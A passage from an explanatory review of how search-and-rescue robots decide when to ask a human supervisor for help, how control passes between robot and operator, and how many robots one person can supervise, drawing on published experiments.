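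A sensible display for her might always show each robot's current goal, and show its position error only when the error is large enough to spoil a report. But a screen without warnings could mean that all is well or that the warning software has failed. She could check by occasionally testing a robot herself, for example by picking a numbered door in its camera picture and confirming that the door appears in the same place on the map.

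## When a robot should ask for help

Checks like this take time that the supervisor could spend on survivor pictures, so it would be better if the robots asked for help when they needed it. A help request is a message in which a robot asks for a decision, information or control. A tunnel robot that sends one at every puddle is more work for the supervisor than a robot she drives herself, but if it never sends any, it may sit wedged under a beam until she happens to look at it.

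### A rule for asking

Suppose a robot is about to cross loose rubble. Let *p* be the chance that it fails if it carries on alone, *h* the chance that help would prevent the failure, *L* the loss if it fails, and *c* the cost of interrupting the supervisor. *L* and *c* need the same unit, such as minutes of search time. Carrying on alone costs *pL* on average. If the robot asks, it still fails with probability *p*(1 − *h*), so the average cost is *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + *c*. Asking is cheaper when

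*p × h × L > c*

Suppose a robot's chance of failure is 0.2, a failure wastes 20 minutes and an interruption takes 1 minute. If help works with probability 0.6, asking saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 20 = 2.4 minutes on average, more than the interruption takes, so the robot asks. If help works with probability 0.2, asking saves only 0.8 minutes, so the robot carries on, even though it is just as likely to fail. A robot can be in real trouble and still have no good reason to ask, for instance when the supervisor's camera picture is too dark for her to judge the rubble better than the software can.

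Help can also turn a success into a failure, as it did when the CSIRO operator steered a robot up a slope, but the formula doesn't include this risk. If *g* is the chance that help causes a failure when the robot would have managed alone, the average saving is *phL* − (1 − *p*)*gL*. When *g* is 0.1, the saving in the first case drops from 2.4 minutes to 0.8, so the robot should no longer ask.

The rule also leaves out delays in getting help. If the robot will reach the rubble in thirty seconds and the supervisor responds that quickly in only half of cases, *h* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the saving falls to 1.2 minutes. The robot could stop and wait for her, but then the waiting time has to be added to *c*. The rule also compares asking now only with never asking, although a robot can often try for another ten seconds and see whether the problem goes away.

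When an action could cause irreversible harm, such as pushing a slab onto a survivor, it is more sensible to require approval every time than to rely on this calculation. A team can't make up for that harm as it can for twenty lost minutes. Engineers could give the outcome a huge *L*, say 10,000 minutes, but with *h* at 0.6, the robot would then ask whenever the chance of harm exceeded 1 in 6,000. No software can estimate chances that small in a collapsed tunnel.

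The rule's most serious weakness is that *p* is only the software's estimate. A robot whose position estimate has drifted may compute a chance of failure close to zero because its map shows no problem. Under the rule, it then doesn't ask for help, and choosing better values of *L* or *c* won't fix that.

Existing methods rarely compute all four quantities. Most of them estimate one or two and ignore the rest.

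| Method | Inputs | Output | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Distance moved, new ground covered | An alert after a set time without progress | The robot was only planning, or is driving steadily towards a drop |
| Self-assessment | Expected performance, or uncertainty about the next action | An alert when the robot's score is poor | The software is confident and wrong |
| Detection of irreversible states | The current state and the next action | A warning before a step the robot can't undo | The danger is of a type the detector has no examples of |
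| Conformal prediction | Scored candidate actions and labelled past cases | The actions that remain plausible, and a question unless exactly one remains | The new situation is unlike the past cases |
| Learned alert policy | Recent progress, the local map, earlier interventions | A choice between asking and carrying on | The training reward leaves out something that matters |

### Fixed thresholds

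A fixed threshold is the simplest method, and many working systems use one. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version, which raises a "stuck" alert if the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, and an "inefficiency" alert if the explored area hasn't grown for 10 seconds.

The supervisor can learn exactly what such an alert means, which is an advantage. But it comes only after the robot has lost time, and it goes off whether or not she can do anything about the problem. A robot that pauses to plan a difficult route will trigger it. So will a healthy robot driving back through explored tunnel to deliver its data, unless engineers switch off the second alert for that journey.

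### Assessing its own competence

A robot could instead ask for help when it expects to do badly. Jiang and colleagues mention a system by Chung and others that requested help when the robot's expected performance dropped, and another by Igbinedion and Karaman that used uncertainty in the navigation software. Jiang and colleagues object that Chung's system assumes human input is equally useful everywhere, which amounts to treating *h* as a constant.

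Another weakness is that the estimate often comes from the same software that is about to fail. The software may also be uncertain because it is dividing its confidence between two equally good ways round a pillar, although either would work. Lack of knowledge is a better reason to ask for help, as when the software has never encountered standing water. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that several common scores mainly reflect the spread of a model's own predictions, which is closer to the pillar case. Other scores in the same work measure how far two separately trained policies disagree. The policies should mostly agree in familiar conditions, so disagreement is a better sign that neither has learned what to do.

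A supervisor's trust in the robot can also affect whether it should ask for help. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot collecting objects from grocery shelves chooses between trying by itself and asking a person to teleoperate it. The person may interrupt an attempt that looks likely to fail. A distrustful supervisor may stop attempts that would have worked, which reduces the benefit of trying alone.

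### Steps the robot can't undo

A detector of irreversible states focuses on *L*. In the tunnel, it might warn before a robot drives down a 30-centimetre ledge that the robot can't climb back up. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Xie and others in which a robot asked for help in states that might be irreversible.

The warning has to come before the action, so the software must predict what the action will do. *ReAP* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the consequences of a proposed action and scores their risk before the robot moves, though it predicts failure in general rather than irreversible harm.

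Such a detector is difficult to tune for rubble, where many useful steps are hard to reverse. If it warns about every small drop, the supervisor will soon approve its requests without looking, but a less sensitive detector will miss some of the drops that matter. It can also recognise only the dangers covered by its training examples or its designers' rules, which may include ledges and water but not a roof that the robot's own vibration could bring down.

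### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a program's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a large language model, in a system called KnowNo. Much of the later work on help requests builds on this paper.

Suppose the tunnel supervisor tells a robot to look inside the minibus. The language model generates four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then prompts the model with a multiple-choice question about which of the five is right, and uses the model's probabilities for the five answer letters as the scores.

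These scores may be badly overconfident, so engineers calibrate them first. They collect *N* example situations and have a person mark the right option in each. For each example, they subtract the model's probability for the right option from 1, so a high value means the model did badly. For an acceptable failure rate of ε, they sort these values from smallest to largest and set *q* to the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

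With 99 examples and a permitted failure rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th value. Suppose *q* is 0.75. The robot then keeps options that score at least 0.25. For the minibus, the model gives 0.48 to the left window, 0.31 to the right window, 0.12 to the rear door and less to the rest. The robot keeps both windows, so it asks the supervisor which one she wants. If the model had given the left window 0.80, no other option could have reached 0.25, and the robot would have gone to the left window without asking.

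In a plan with several steps, each action changes the situations that follow, so Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example. They score it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability.

In a test of this version, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The tasks were ambiguous by design, so a robot with clear instructions would ask less often, but the success rate here depended heavily on the person's answers.

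### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration examples, the robot and its helper will complete at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks drawn from the same distribution. KnowNo used 400 examples and set δ to 0.01. Because the examples may be unrepresentative by chance, the calibration has to be stricter than the target. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing 85% task completion requires calibrating for about 89%.

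The guarantee covers the average over tasks rather than any single decision, so if smoky passages are rare among those tasks, the robot could choose wrongly in most of them and still meet its target. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, so a worse planner can meet the same target by asking more. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the share of correct plans still met the target of 85%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for their usual model.

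The guarantee assumes that the helper answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption did not always hold in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The plans were right in 87% of cases, above the target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

The most serious condition for a rescue robot is that new situations must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment or operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as things that break this condition in use. A collapsed tunnel involves most of these at once. A team could calibrate the robot in a mock tunnel, but the guarantee would then hold only for that tunnel and others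 like it.

Statisticians have extended the method to changing conditions by giving more weight to examples that resemble the new situation. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these versions are hard to use in practice because they require estimating how the old and new distributions differ. That is particularly difficult for complex data, which would include camera images.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with steps the robot can't carry out. The software predicts the outcomes of several movements the robot might make, and a vision-language model compares descriptions of these outcomes with the instruction. Conformal prediction then shortens the list. If one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to demonstrate or correct the movement. Separating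 the two kinds of request would be useful in the tunnel, because the supervisor can answer "left or right window?" while looking at another robot, but she can't take over the controls while doing so.

### Robots run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands, so there may be no short list of written options to show the supervisor. Its errors can also build up gradually, for example as a gripper drifts away from a cup, so software has to monitor it throughout the task.

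Failure monitors differ in the signals they use and in how they decide when to raise an alert. The monitors reviewed in *VLA-Scope* (2026) use inconsistent actions, unfamiliar observations or activity inside the model. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) includes a monitor that uses a separate vision-language model to check whether the robot is failing, based on the latest camera frames. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses two scores and raises an alert if either crosses its threshold. *FailureSpot* (2026) changes the threshold during the task because the failure score rises and falls even when the task is going well.

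*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trained a small classifier to detect when a robot needs help, based on how its model's uncertainty changes as it produces each command. People had labelled every step of the training runs as needing help or not. On familiar tasks with a real robot arm, the classifier caught 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its alerts were justified. Conformal thresholds, which the researchers had set to miss at most a fifth of such steps, caught 74% to 82%, but only about a third of their alerts were justified. A detector can easily meet a limit on missed failures by raising many false alarms.

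Labelling every step is slow and rather subjective, so Karli and colleagues also tried training only on whether each run succeeded. This version raised fewer alerts in successful runs (0.12 per run instead of 0.71), but in failed runs it raised its first alert later, at about the eighth step rather than between the fifth and sixth.

Most guarantees for these monitors have the opposite gap and limit only false alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, set a limit on false alarms and a minimum for failures caught before they happen. With both figures, an engineer can work out what an alarm means. If a share π of runs fail, the monitor catches at least a share β of those in time, and at most a share α of successful runs set off an alarm, then

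*chance of failure after an alarm ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)*

If π = 0.2, β = 0.6 and α = 0.2, an alarm raises the chance of failure from 0.2 to at least 0.43, which can replace *p* in the rule for asking. Even if help works only one time in five, asking now saves 0.43 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.7 minutes, so the robot that did not ask earlier should ask after an alarm.

On simulated tasks that the monitor had trained on, both limits held in every run that the calibration certified. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the target, compared with at most 21% for the older methods. The calibration also left 4 to 7 of the 14 runs uncertified because the monitor couldn't meet the requested rates, which a rescue team could then learn before sending the robot into the tunnel.

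Detecting failures early is still hard on new tasks. In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues on a real robot arm, the monitor scored 47.6 out of 100 for early detection on familiar tasks and 25.8 on new ones. Random alarms would score about 20 at best. A language model labelled when each failure began, so some of the measured error may come from mistakes in the labels.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe software that predicts how far a robot's next action will be from an expert's and asks for help when that distance exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using the result that matters most, whether the robot finishes the task, by running complete tasks with many candidate thresholds and counting the failures. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 20% and the robot fails 10 times in 100 runs with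 one candidate. If the true failure rate were 20%, the chance of 10 or fewer failures would be only 0.6%, so the threshold is probably safe. The test gets stricter as the number of candidates grows, because more candidates give more chances for one to pass by luck.

In simulation, the system reached its target in 11 of 12 settings, though some targets were as low as 35%. With one of the three models, success averaged 62.8% without help, 65.5% with help at random moments and 72.0% with the same amount of help at moments the software chose. Random help therefore added 2.7 percentage points, and choosing the moments added another 6.5. But the "expert" was another trained program that always answered at once, and the robot asked it for help at 49% of decision points. A human supervisor who had to answer that often might save little effort compared with driving the robot.

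Liu and colleagues also store the expert's corrections so that the robot can use them later. This changes the robot's behavior, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold, and they recalibrate it with new runs after every update. A robot that learns during a rescue would also need recalibration, but rescuers will not stop the search to run a few hundred test tasks.

### A policy that learns when help is useful

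Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to decide when to ask for help based on both how well it is likely to do alone and how useful help would be. Their alert policy, a neural network, repeatedly chooses between continuing alone and asking for help. Its inputs are the recent history of the robot's speed, movement and explored area, the time since the last alert, and a local map of how hard the ground is to cross.

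While learning this choice, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how useful an intervention would be. The training labels for the first prediction come from periods when the robot wasn't following a person's waypoint, and those for the second are based on how much the explored area grew after past interventions. The two predictions correspond roughly to 1 − *p* and *h*. They don't trigger the alert, but learning them helps the network pick up features that matter for the decision. The alert depends on two other values, which estimate the total future reward from asking and from carrying on. Because these estimates include later steps, the policy can in principle learn to wait.

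The reward is 1 point for each step that covers new ground and −1 for each step that doesn't. An alert that leads to a useful intervention earns between 6 and 11 points, depending on the ground gained. If the intervention brings no progress, the alert loses a point. If nobody responds, the alert loses a point when the robot makes progress anyway and earns one when the robot stays stuck. The scheme subtracts nothing for the supervisor's time when help works, so *c* is missing in exactly those cases. A successful alert always earns more than several steps of unaided progress, even if the robot was about to free itself.

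The policy learned from recordings of 134 episodes in simulated tunnels, rather than by trying out alerts on people. The recordings came from the study in which Jiang and colleagues compared novices with experts. The researchers added artificial interventions that imitated both groups, producing more than 99,000 training sequences. However, all these sequences derive from that study's four tunnels, each with a built-in failure.

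They first compared the policy with other methods in simulation, on new maps. One alternative, the closest in the study to the *p × h × L* rule, used the two predictions directly and had the robot ask for help whenever expected progress was low and the expected value of help was high enough.

| Average area explored in simulation | Expert-like help | Novice-like help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 199 m² | 190 m² |
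| The two predictions used directly | 219 m² | 205 m² |
| Learned policy | 232 m² | 217 m² |

The simple rule achieved more than half of the learned policy's gain over fixed thresholds, so much of the benefit seems to come from estimating the value of help at all, and somewhat less from the more elaborate learning. The researchers also replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more when it got help. The comparison matters because a robot that recovers after an alert might have recovered anyway.

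### The trial with a Spot robot

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed thresholds, and one with alerts triggered by the learned policy. They could place waypoints to help the robot, but they also had to check pictures of objects it had detected, much as the tunnel supervisor would.

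| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot covered 14% more ground and sent 37% fewer alerts with the learned policy than with fixed thresholds. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in alerts was only barely so. Workload was also significantly lower with the learned policy than in either other condition. Participants said alerts helped most while they were busy with the pictures, because they no longer had to keep looking back at the robot.

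Neither trust nor recovery time changed significantly. Participants rated the two types of alert about equally useful, although one worked better. Fixed thresholds scored slightly higher for trust, but the gap is small enough to be chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest the scores were higher because those alerts came at moments people recognise, such as when the robot stands still. The questionnaire measured only how much people trusted the robot, not whether their trust was calibrated.

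This is the best evidence so far that a robot exploring difficult ground can learn when to ask for help, since it comes from real people and a real robot. But it covers only one task at one site, and the researchers had already run the robot there alone to find where it got into difficulty, so they knew it would have reasons to ask. On the real robot, the only alternative they tested was fixed thresholds, and thresholds tuned for that site might have done better. The results also don't show whether people checked the pictures more accurately when they had fewer alerts, which would matter more to a rescue team than the area covered.

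Even the learned policy sent an alert about every 56 seconds. One person can manage that with one robot, but three robots at that rate would together send an alert about every 19 seconds, and the policy has no way to decide which robot should wait.

The policy can also ask for help only with problems that look like a loss of progress, because the reward measures progress by explored area. A robot whose position estimate is drifting still adds new ground to its map, and one driving under an unstable roof may be exploring quickly. The tunnel supervisor would therefore still need a rule that makes the robot wait for her approval before dangerous steps, and she would have to check for drift herself.

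## How control passes between robot and person

Control passes between robot and supervisor when the robot asks for help or the supervisor steps in unasked. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a display for supervising drone fleets, counts these handovers among the most demanding moments of supervision. The supervisor may have lost track of the robot while it drove itself. There may also be a *mode error*, in which the system doesn't behave as the supervisor expects, for instance because she thinks she has control when the robot is still driving itself.

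### A handover in a narrow gap

Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide is driving through a 75-centimetre gap between a lorry and a tunnel wall. Halfway through, its lidar detects dust as an obstacle, so the planner can't find a path. The supervisor, who is studying a picture of a survivor, has to take over.

The *trigger* may be the robot's request, the supervisor's own decision or a rule in the software. In this case the robot asks late, when it has only 7.5 centimetres on each side. If it had asked at the entrance to the gap, the supervisor would have had room for a mistake. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a rule for the timing. In simplified form, the robot keeps control until the expected benefit of human control reaches *H/p*, where *H* is a penalty the designer sets and *p* is the person's tendency to override the robot. If *H*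 is 2 minutes, an alert supervisor with a *p* of 0.5 takes over when that would save 4 minutes, but a tired one with a *p* of 0.1 takes over only when that would save 20. The rule may describe tired people accurately, but the robot could get stuck before a tired supervisor takes over.

The next step is the *notice* that control has switched. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes software that announced each switch with an aircraft's engine-failure alarm, a spoken message naming the new mode and a notice on the screen. These alerts make the switch hard to miss, but they don't tell the operator why it happened. In the gap, "no path ahead, wall 7 centimetres to the left, clear behind" would be more useful than an alarm.

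The supervisor then needs time to regain awareness of the situation. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites research showing that car drivers don't slow down enough for a bend unless they scan it about five to eight seconds beforehand. The tunnel supervisor may need longer because she must work out where the camera is pointing and whether the obstacle is real. If she turns the robot immediately, its back end may swing into the lorry.

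During the *transfer of authority*, the software has to stop sending driving commands at the moment the joystick starts working. If the two overlap, the motors receive conflicting commands. If the operator is already pushing the joystick forward when it becomes active, the robot lurches, so a sensible design would keep the robot still until she has centred the joystick.

The robot then sends a *confirmation* that she has control. If this message is lost, she may think the robot is still driving itself while its software is waiting for her commands. More confirmations can't remove the doubt completely, because the last one could always be lost. The design therefore has to make such a misunderstanding harmless, for example by letting a robot under manual control move only while it receives fresh commands.

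The *return to autonomy* can also cause problems. Once the robot is through, the software has to plan from the robot's new position, or the robot may follow its old path back into the gap. The false obstacle may still be on its map. If the supervisor goes back to her pictures without returning control, the robot will sit idle while she assumes it is exploring.

### Who may change the level

Researchers have several names for arrangements in which a robot's autonomy changes during a mission. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers and found that the field lacks consistent terms. A useful distinction is that in *adjustable autonomy*, the person or a fixed rule sets the level, while in *mixed initiative*, both the person and the software can change it during the task. In *shared control*, both steer at once and software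 combines their commands. (Some researchers use "adjustable autonomy" for mixed initiative too.)

In a quarry, Oberacker and colleagues tested robots with adjustable autonomy. The operator could drive a robot directly, send it to a chosen position, or mark points of interest for the robots to visit by themselves. For some measurements, a robot paused its mission until the operator supplied a suitable position.

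With adjustable autonomy, the supervisor could take the joystick at the gap and keep it until she had finished. Under mixed initiative, the software could take control back if she appeared to be making no progress. With shared control, she would steer while the software adjusted her steering to keep the robot from hitting the wall.

### When an average is worse than either command

The simplest form of shared control uses the formula

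*u = (1 − a) × human input + a × robot input*

where *u* is the command that reaches the motors and *a* is the robot's share, from 0 to 1. At 0 the person has full control and at 1 the robot does, which is why *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending. The remotely operated robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) used a constant equal split.

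Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead of the tunnel robot, with a narrow gap to its left and a wide one to its right. The supervisor steers 30 degrees left because she thinks the minibus is behind the narrow gap. The planner steers 30 degrees right, towards the easier route. If left is negative and *a* is 0.5, the combined command is 0.5 × (−30) + 0.5 × 30 = 0, so the robot drives into the pillar, although either command alone would have missed it. Raising *a* to 0.6 turns the robot only 6 degrees to the right, which may not be enough to miss the pillar.

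*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the same point about whole paths: the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. Averaging does little harm when the supervisor and the software choose the same side of the pillar and differ by a few degrees, but it becomes dangerous when they choose opposite sides.

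Software could instead pick the command closest to what the person wants from those it considers safe. The robot would then take the narrow gap if its lidar showed enough room. But if a false reading made the gap look too narrow, the robot would go right, and the supervisor would need a way to overrule it.

### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues tested mixed initiative on a robot that could either drive itself or obey a joystick. Their software ran a second planner on an idealised map, free of sensor noise and unexpected obstacles, to calculate how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The difference between that speed and the robot's actual speed was the error. To ignore brief disturbances, the software smoothed it:

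*new error = 0.06 × latest reading + 0.94 × previous error*

When the smoothed error reached about 0.07 metres per second, the software switched control between the person and the robot. It did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the driver might be backing out of a corner. The largest possible reading was 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that had been on schedule stopped dead, the smoothed error would pass the threshold after 20 readings. The researchers had set these values by replaying earlier trials to find the settings that best matched when people had chosen to switch.

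In a simulation, 16 people drove a robot through an arena and back. Artificial sensor noise disrupted the robot's autonomous driving in one area, and in another the operators had to compare pictures of rotated shapes. Twelve people then used a real robot to search part of a university building. They had to find stuffed animals and sketch their positions on a floor plan. A meerkat represented a living victim, and a teddy bear represented a dead one.

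| Who could switch control | Time, simulation | Workload, simulation | Time, real robot | Workload, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (teleoperation only) | not compared | not compared | 366 s | 38.9 |
| Operator | 419 s | 43.6 | 328 s | 25.9 |
| Software | 392 s | 28.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Both | 374 s | 33.2 | 350 s | 29.9 |

In the simulation, runs were significantly faster with mixed initiative, where both the operator and the software could switch control, than when only one of them could. However, the operator-only results came from an experiment the same participants had done seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the average mixed-initiative run.

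With the real robot, the order of the conditions varied between participants, and mixed initiative's advantage disappeared. Operators were significantly faster when they could switch control themselves than when they used only teleoperation, but mixed initiative didn't differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues put a box in an office doorway, which left a narrow passage that wasn't on the map. Some operators struggled to get through, and the software treated their slow progress as poor driving and switched to autonomy. The operators then switched back to finish the manoeuvre. The same thing happened when people drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The researchers call this repeated overriding *conflict for control*. They had built in a pause of a couple of seconds after each switch, but it didn't prevent the conflict.

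The number of switches fits this explanation. Runs under mixed initiative had about six more switches than runs where only the operator could switch. The software made 3.4 switches per run, so the operators must have made about 2.6 more than they did without it, probably to take back control. Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer, though that may be partly because it stepped in more often with weaker drivers.

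Operators are often right to drive slowly through a narrow gap, but the error measure can't distinguish careful driving from struggling. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) gave the software more information. A webcam tracked whether the operator was facing the screen, and a program estimated where the operator was trying to go. If the operator seemed to be exploring an object of interest, the software left the operator in control. If the operator looked away while driving, the software took over.

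Thirteen people tried both versions in a simulated disaster site. Conflicts noted by the experimenters fell from 9.9 to 4.8 per run, which is still about one a minute in a run of four and a half minutes. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run. Completion time and workload didn't change significantly. The method relied on prior knowledge of the area, so a supervisor heading for a newly opened hole in a collapsed tunnel might look as if she had lost her way.

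Chiou and colleagues also suggest that the operator and the software negotiate control. The operator could refuse to give up control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software could require a handover in a critical situation.

### Limiting what the person can override

Earlier experiments at the Idaho National Laboratory ran into the same problem. Operators who couldn't predict what the robot would do ended up in what *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools* calls a "fight for control". Those who understood and trusted the robot's behaviour did better than they had with teleoperation, but those who were confused by its initiative did worse.

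The laboratory's robots offered five modes.

| Mode | Operator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Does everything | Takes no initiative |
| Safe | Drives | Prevents collisions |
| Shared | Gives directions and can override | Drives and picks its route |
| Collaborative tasking | Marks destinations or areas on the map | Plans and drives |
| Autonomous | Gives no input | Does the whole task |

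In shared mode, the robot usually chose the widest route. An operator who wanted the narrow one had to take control, point the robot at it and then give control back. Collaborative tasking avoided this by letting the operator name the destination, but it disabled the joystick until the robot had finished that part of the task.

The laboratory compared these two modes by having participants search for items on a course about 15 metres square while doing sums on another screen. The search took about as long in either mode. With collaborative tasking, people answered 89% of the sums correctly and took 25 seconds to respond, compared with 72% and 49 seconds in shared mode. They also reported feeling more in control, although they had less direct control.

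They also made fewer navigation errors, with 81% never trying to drive where the robot couldn't go, compared with 33% in shared mode. However, the count came from the joystick, which didn't work for part of the run, so people had fewer chances to make these errors. The sums are better evidence that the mode left people more attention for other work. Disabling a rescue robot's joystick would still be risky if the map were wrong, and the supervisor would at least need a stop button.

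A more recent comparison, *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from sharing control. People used a joystick to shift a simulated robot's planned path sideways, and the planner still steered around the obstacles it knew about. The system did not average the person's commands with the planner's. An earlier version had dropped the person's correction as soon as the input ended, which felt like "fighting against the robot", so the new version kept the correction for longer.

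Twenty people compared this method of shared control with switching between manual and automatic driving, and another twenty did so while also looking out for animals. The controls had a one-second delay. In the experiment with animals, workload was 50.6 with shared control and 50.3 with switching, and the runs took 324 and 335 seconds. Neither difference was significant, and preferences split evenly. The statistics mostly gave evidence of no difference, rather than just a failure to find one. However, people knew throughout that they had to keep the robot away from toxic pools it couldn't detect, so the experiments didn't test the harder case, in which a supervisor has to take over after ignoring a robot for several minutes.

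### Planning for a person who may not answer

A robot can prepare for a handover long before it needs one. Zilberstein uses the term *semi-autonomous system* for a machine that can work alone under some conditions but may need a person to finish its task. Some of these systems don't include human actions in their plans. NASA's Curiosity rover, for example, enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers to make a new plan. Other systems plan for human actions and account for the chance that a person will be late or make a mistake.

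Such a planner could treat "the supervisor steers through the gap" as a step of unknown duration. The robot would then ask for help at the entrance to the gap, while it is still in radio range and has enough battery to go elsewhere. Without that step in its plan, the robot might drive in and get stuck.

Zilberstein says a system is in a *live state* as long as it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. It reaches a *dead end* when even a person can't rescue the task, for instance when a Mars rover has drained its battery and can't recharge it. A *strong* system plans for human help and always maintains a safe state, even if the person is slow or makes mistakes. To stay safe, it may have to reject a human command that would lead to a dead end.

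Planning for every possibility takes too long in a complicated environment. Zilberstein therefore proposes that the planner first make sure the robot stays in a live state, and only then look for the most efficient way to the goal. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can often guarantee safety even if it doesn't reach the goal. His definition of a strong system assumes that a person will eventually respond. In the tunnel, the robot may never regain radio contact, so its plan also needs a safe ending that doesn't depend on a reply.

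### When the radio goes silent

Losing contact can force a handover without warning. If the supervisor was driving, the robot should cancel her last command as soon as new ones stop arriving, or it will keep moving in the direction she was pushing the joystick. After that, it has four basic choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until a person restarts it | The next movement could injure someone | Nobody can reach the robot by radio where it stopped |
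| Wait for a limited time, then do something else | Interruptions are usually short | The battery runs too low for the journey back |
| Retreat to the last place with a signal | The robot knows a safe route back | Rubble has fallen on the route since |
| Continue | The supervisor has approved the task and its steps are easy to reverse | Nobody can correct a wrong goal |

Reinmund and colleagues note that a disaster robot may need more autonomy when its connection is poor, which is a reason to have it retreat or continue rather than wait for a driver. Chiou and colleagues also give lost communication as a reason to let software take control, though their experiments didn't test this.

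How long a robot can safely wait depends on the machine. Suppose a ground robot has 55% of its battery left and must keep 35% for the journey back and a reserve. If it uses 0.5% per minute standing still, it can wait 40 minutes. A drone with the same figures that uses 4% per minute to hover can wait only 5 minutes. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it has to circle or land, and landing needs clear ground.

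An emergency stop that cuts the power is even less suitable for a drone, which would fall, perhaps onto a survivor. A four-legged robot may collapse, and a tracked one can slide down rubble unless its brakes lock without power. Engineers therefore have to decide for each machine whether the supervisor's stop button cuts the power or brings the robot to a controlled halt.

A stopped robot can also endanger people even when it is stable. Suppose the radio fails while the tunnel robot is in the gap beside the lorry, and the robot stops there with a nearly full battery. By Zilberstein's definition it is in a live state, since the supervisor can finish the task when the signal returns. But the gap may be the only way out for survivors. The planner will avoid stopping there only if its designers have included keeping exits clear among its goals. The robot could then back out before it waits, or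 stay out of the gap when the signal is weak. It should also have a release that lets a rescue crew drag it aside, because the brakes that keep it from sliding down rubble will otherwise hold it in the exit.

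## How many robots one person can supervise

A robot that asks for help may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one. Adding robots can let the team cover more ground, but it also increases the number of requests, and eventually an additional robot spends most of its time waiting. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can supervise before adding more stops improving performance.

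### The fan-out estimate

The usual estimate needs only two figures. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably while unattended. *Interaction time* is how long the supervisor then needs to get it working well again.

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose a tunnel robot explores for 180 seconds before it needs attention, and each interaction takes 30 seconds. After helping one robot, the supervisor has time to help six others before the first needs her again, so she can supervise seven robots.

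Both times depend on the terrain. If rubble cuts the neglect time to 60 seconds, she can supervise only three robots, so a team that was the right size at the tunnel entrance may be far too big at the collapse.

An operator can usually supervise fewer robots than the formula gives. Seven robots that each need 30 seconds of her attention out of every 210 take all of her time, leaving none for survivor pictures. If she keeps a third of her time for pictures, she can supervise only four robots.

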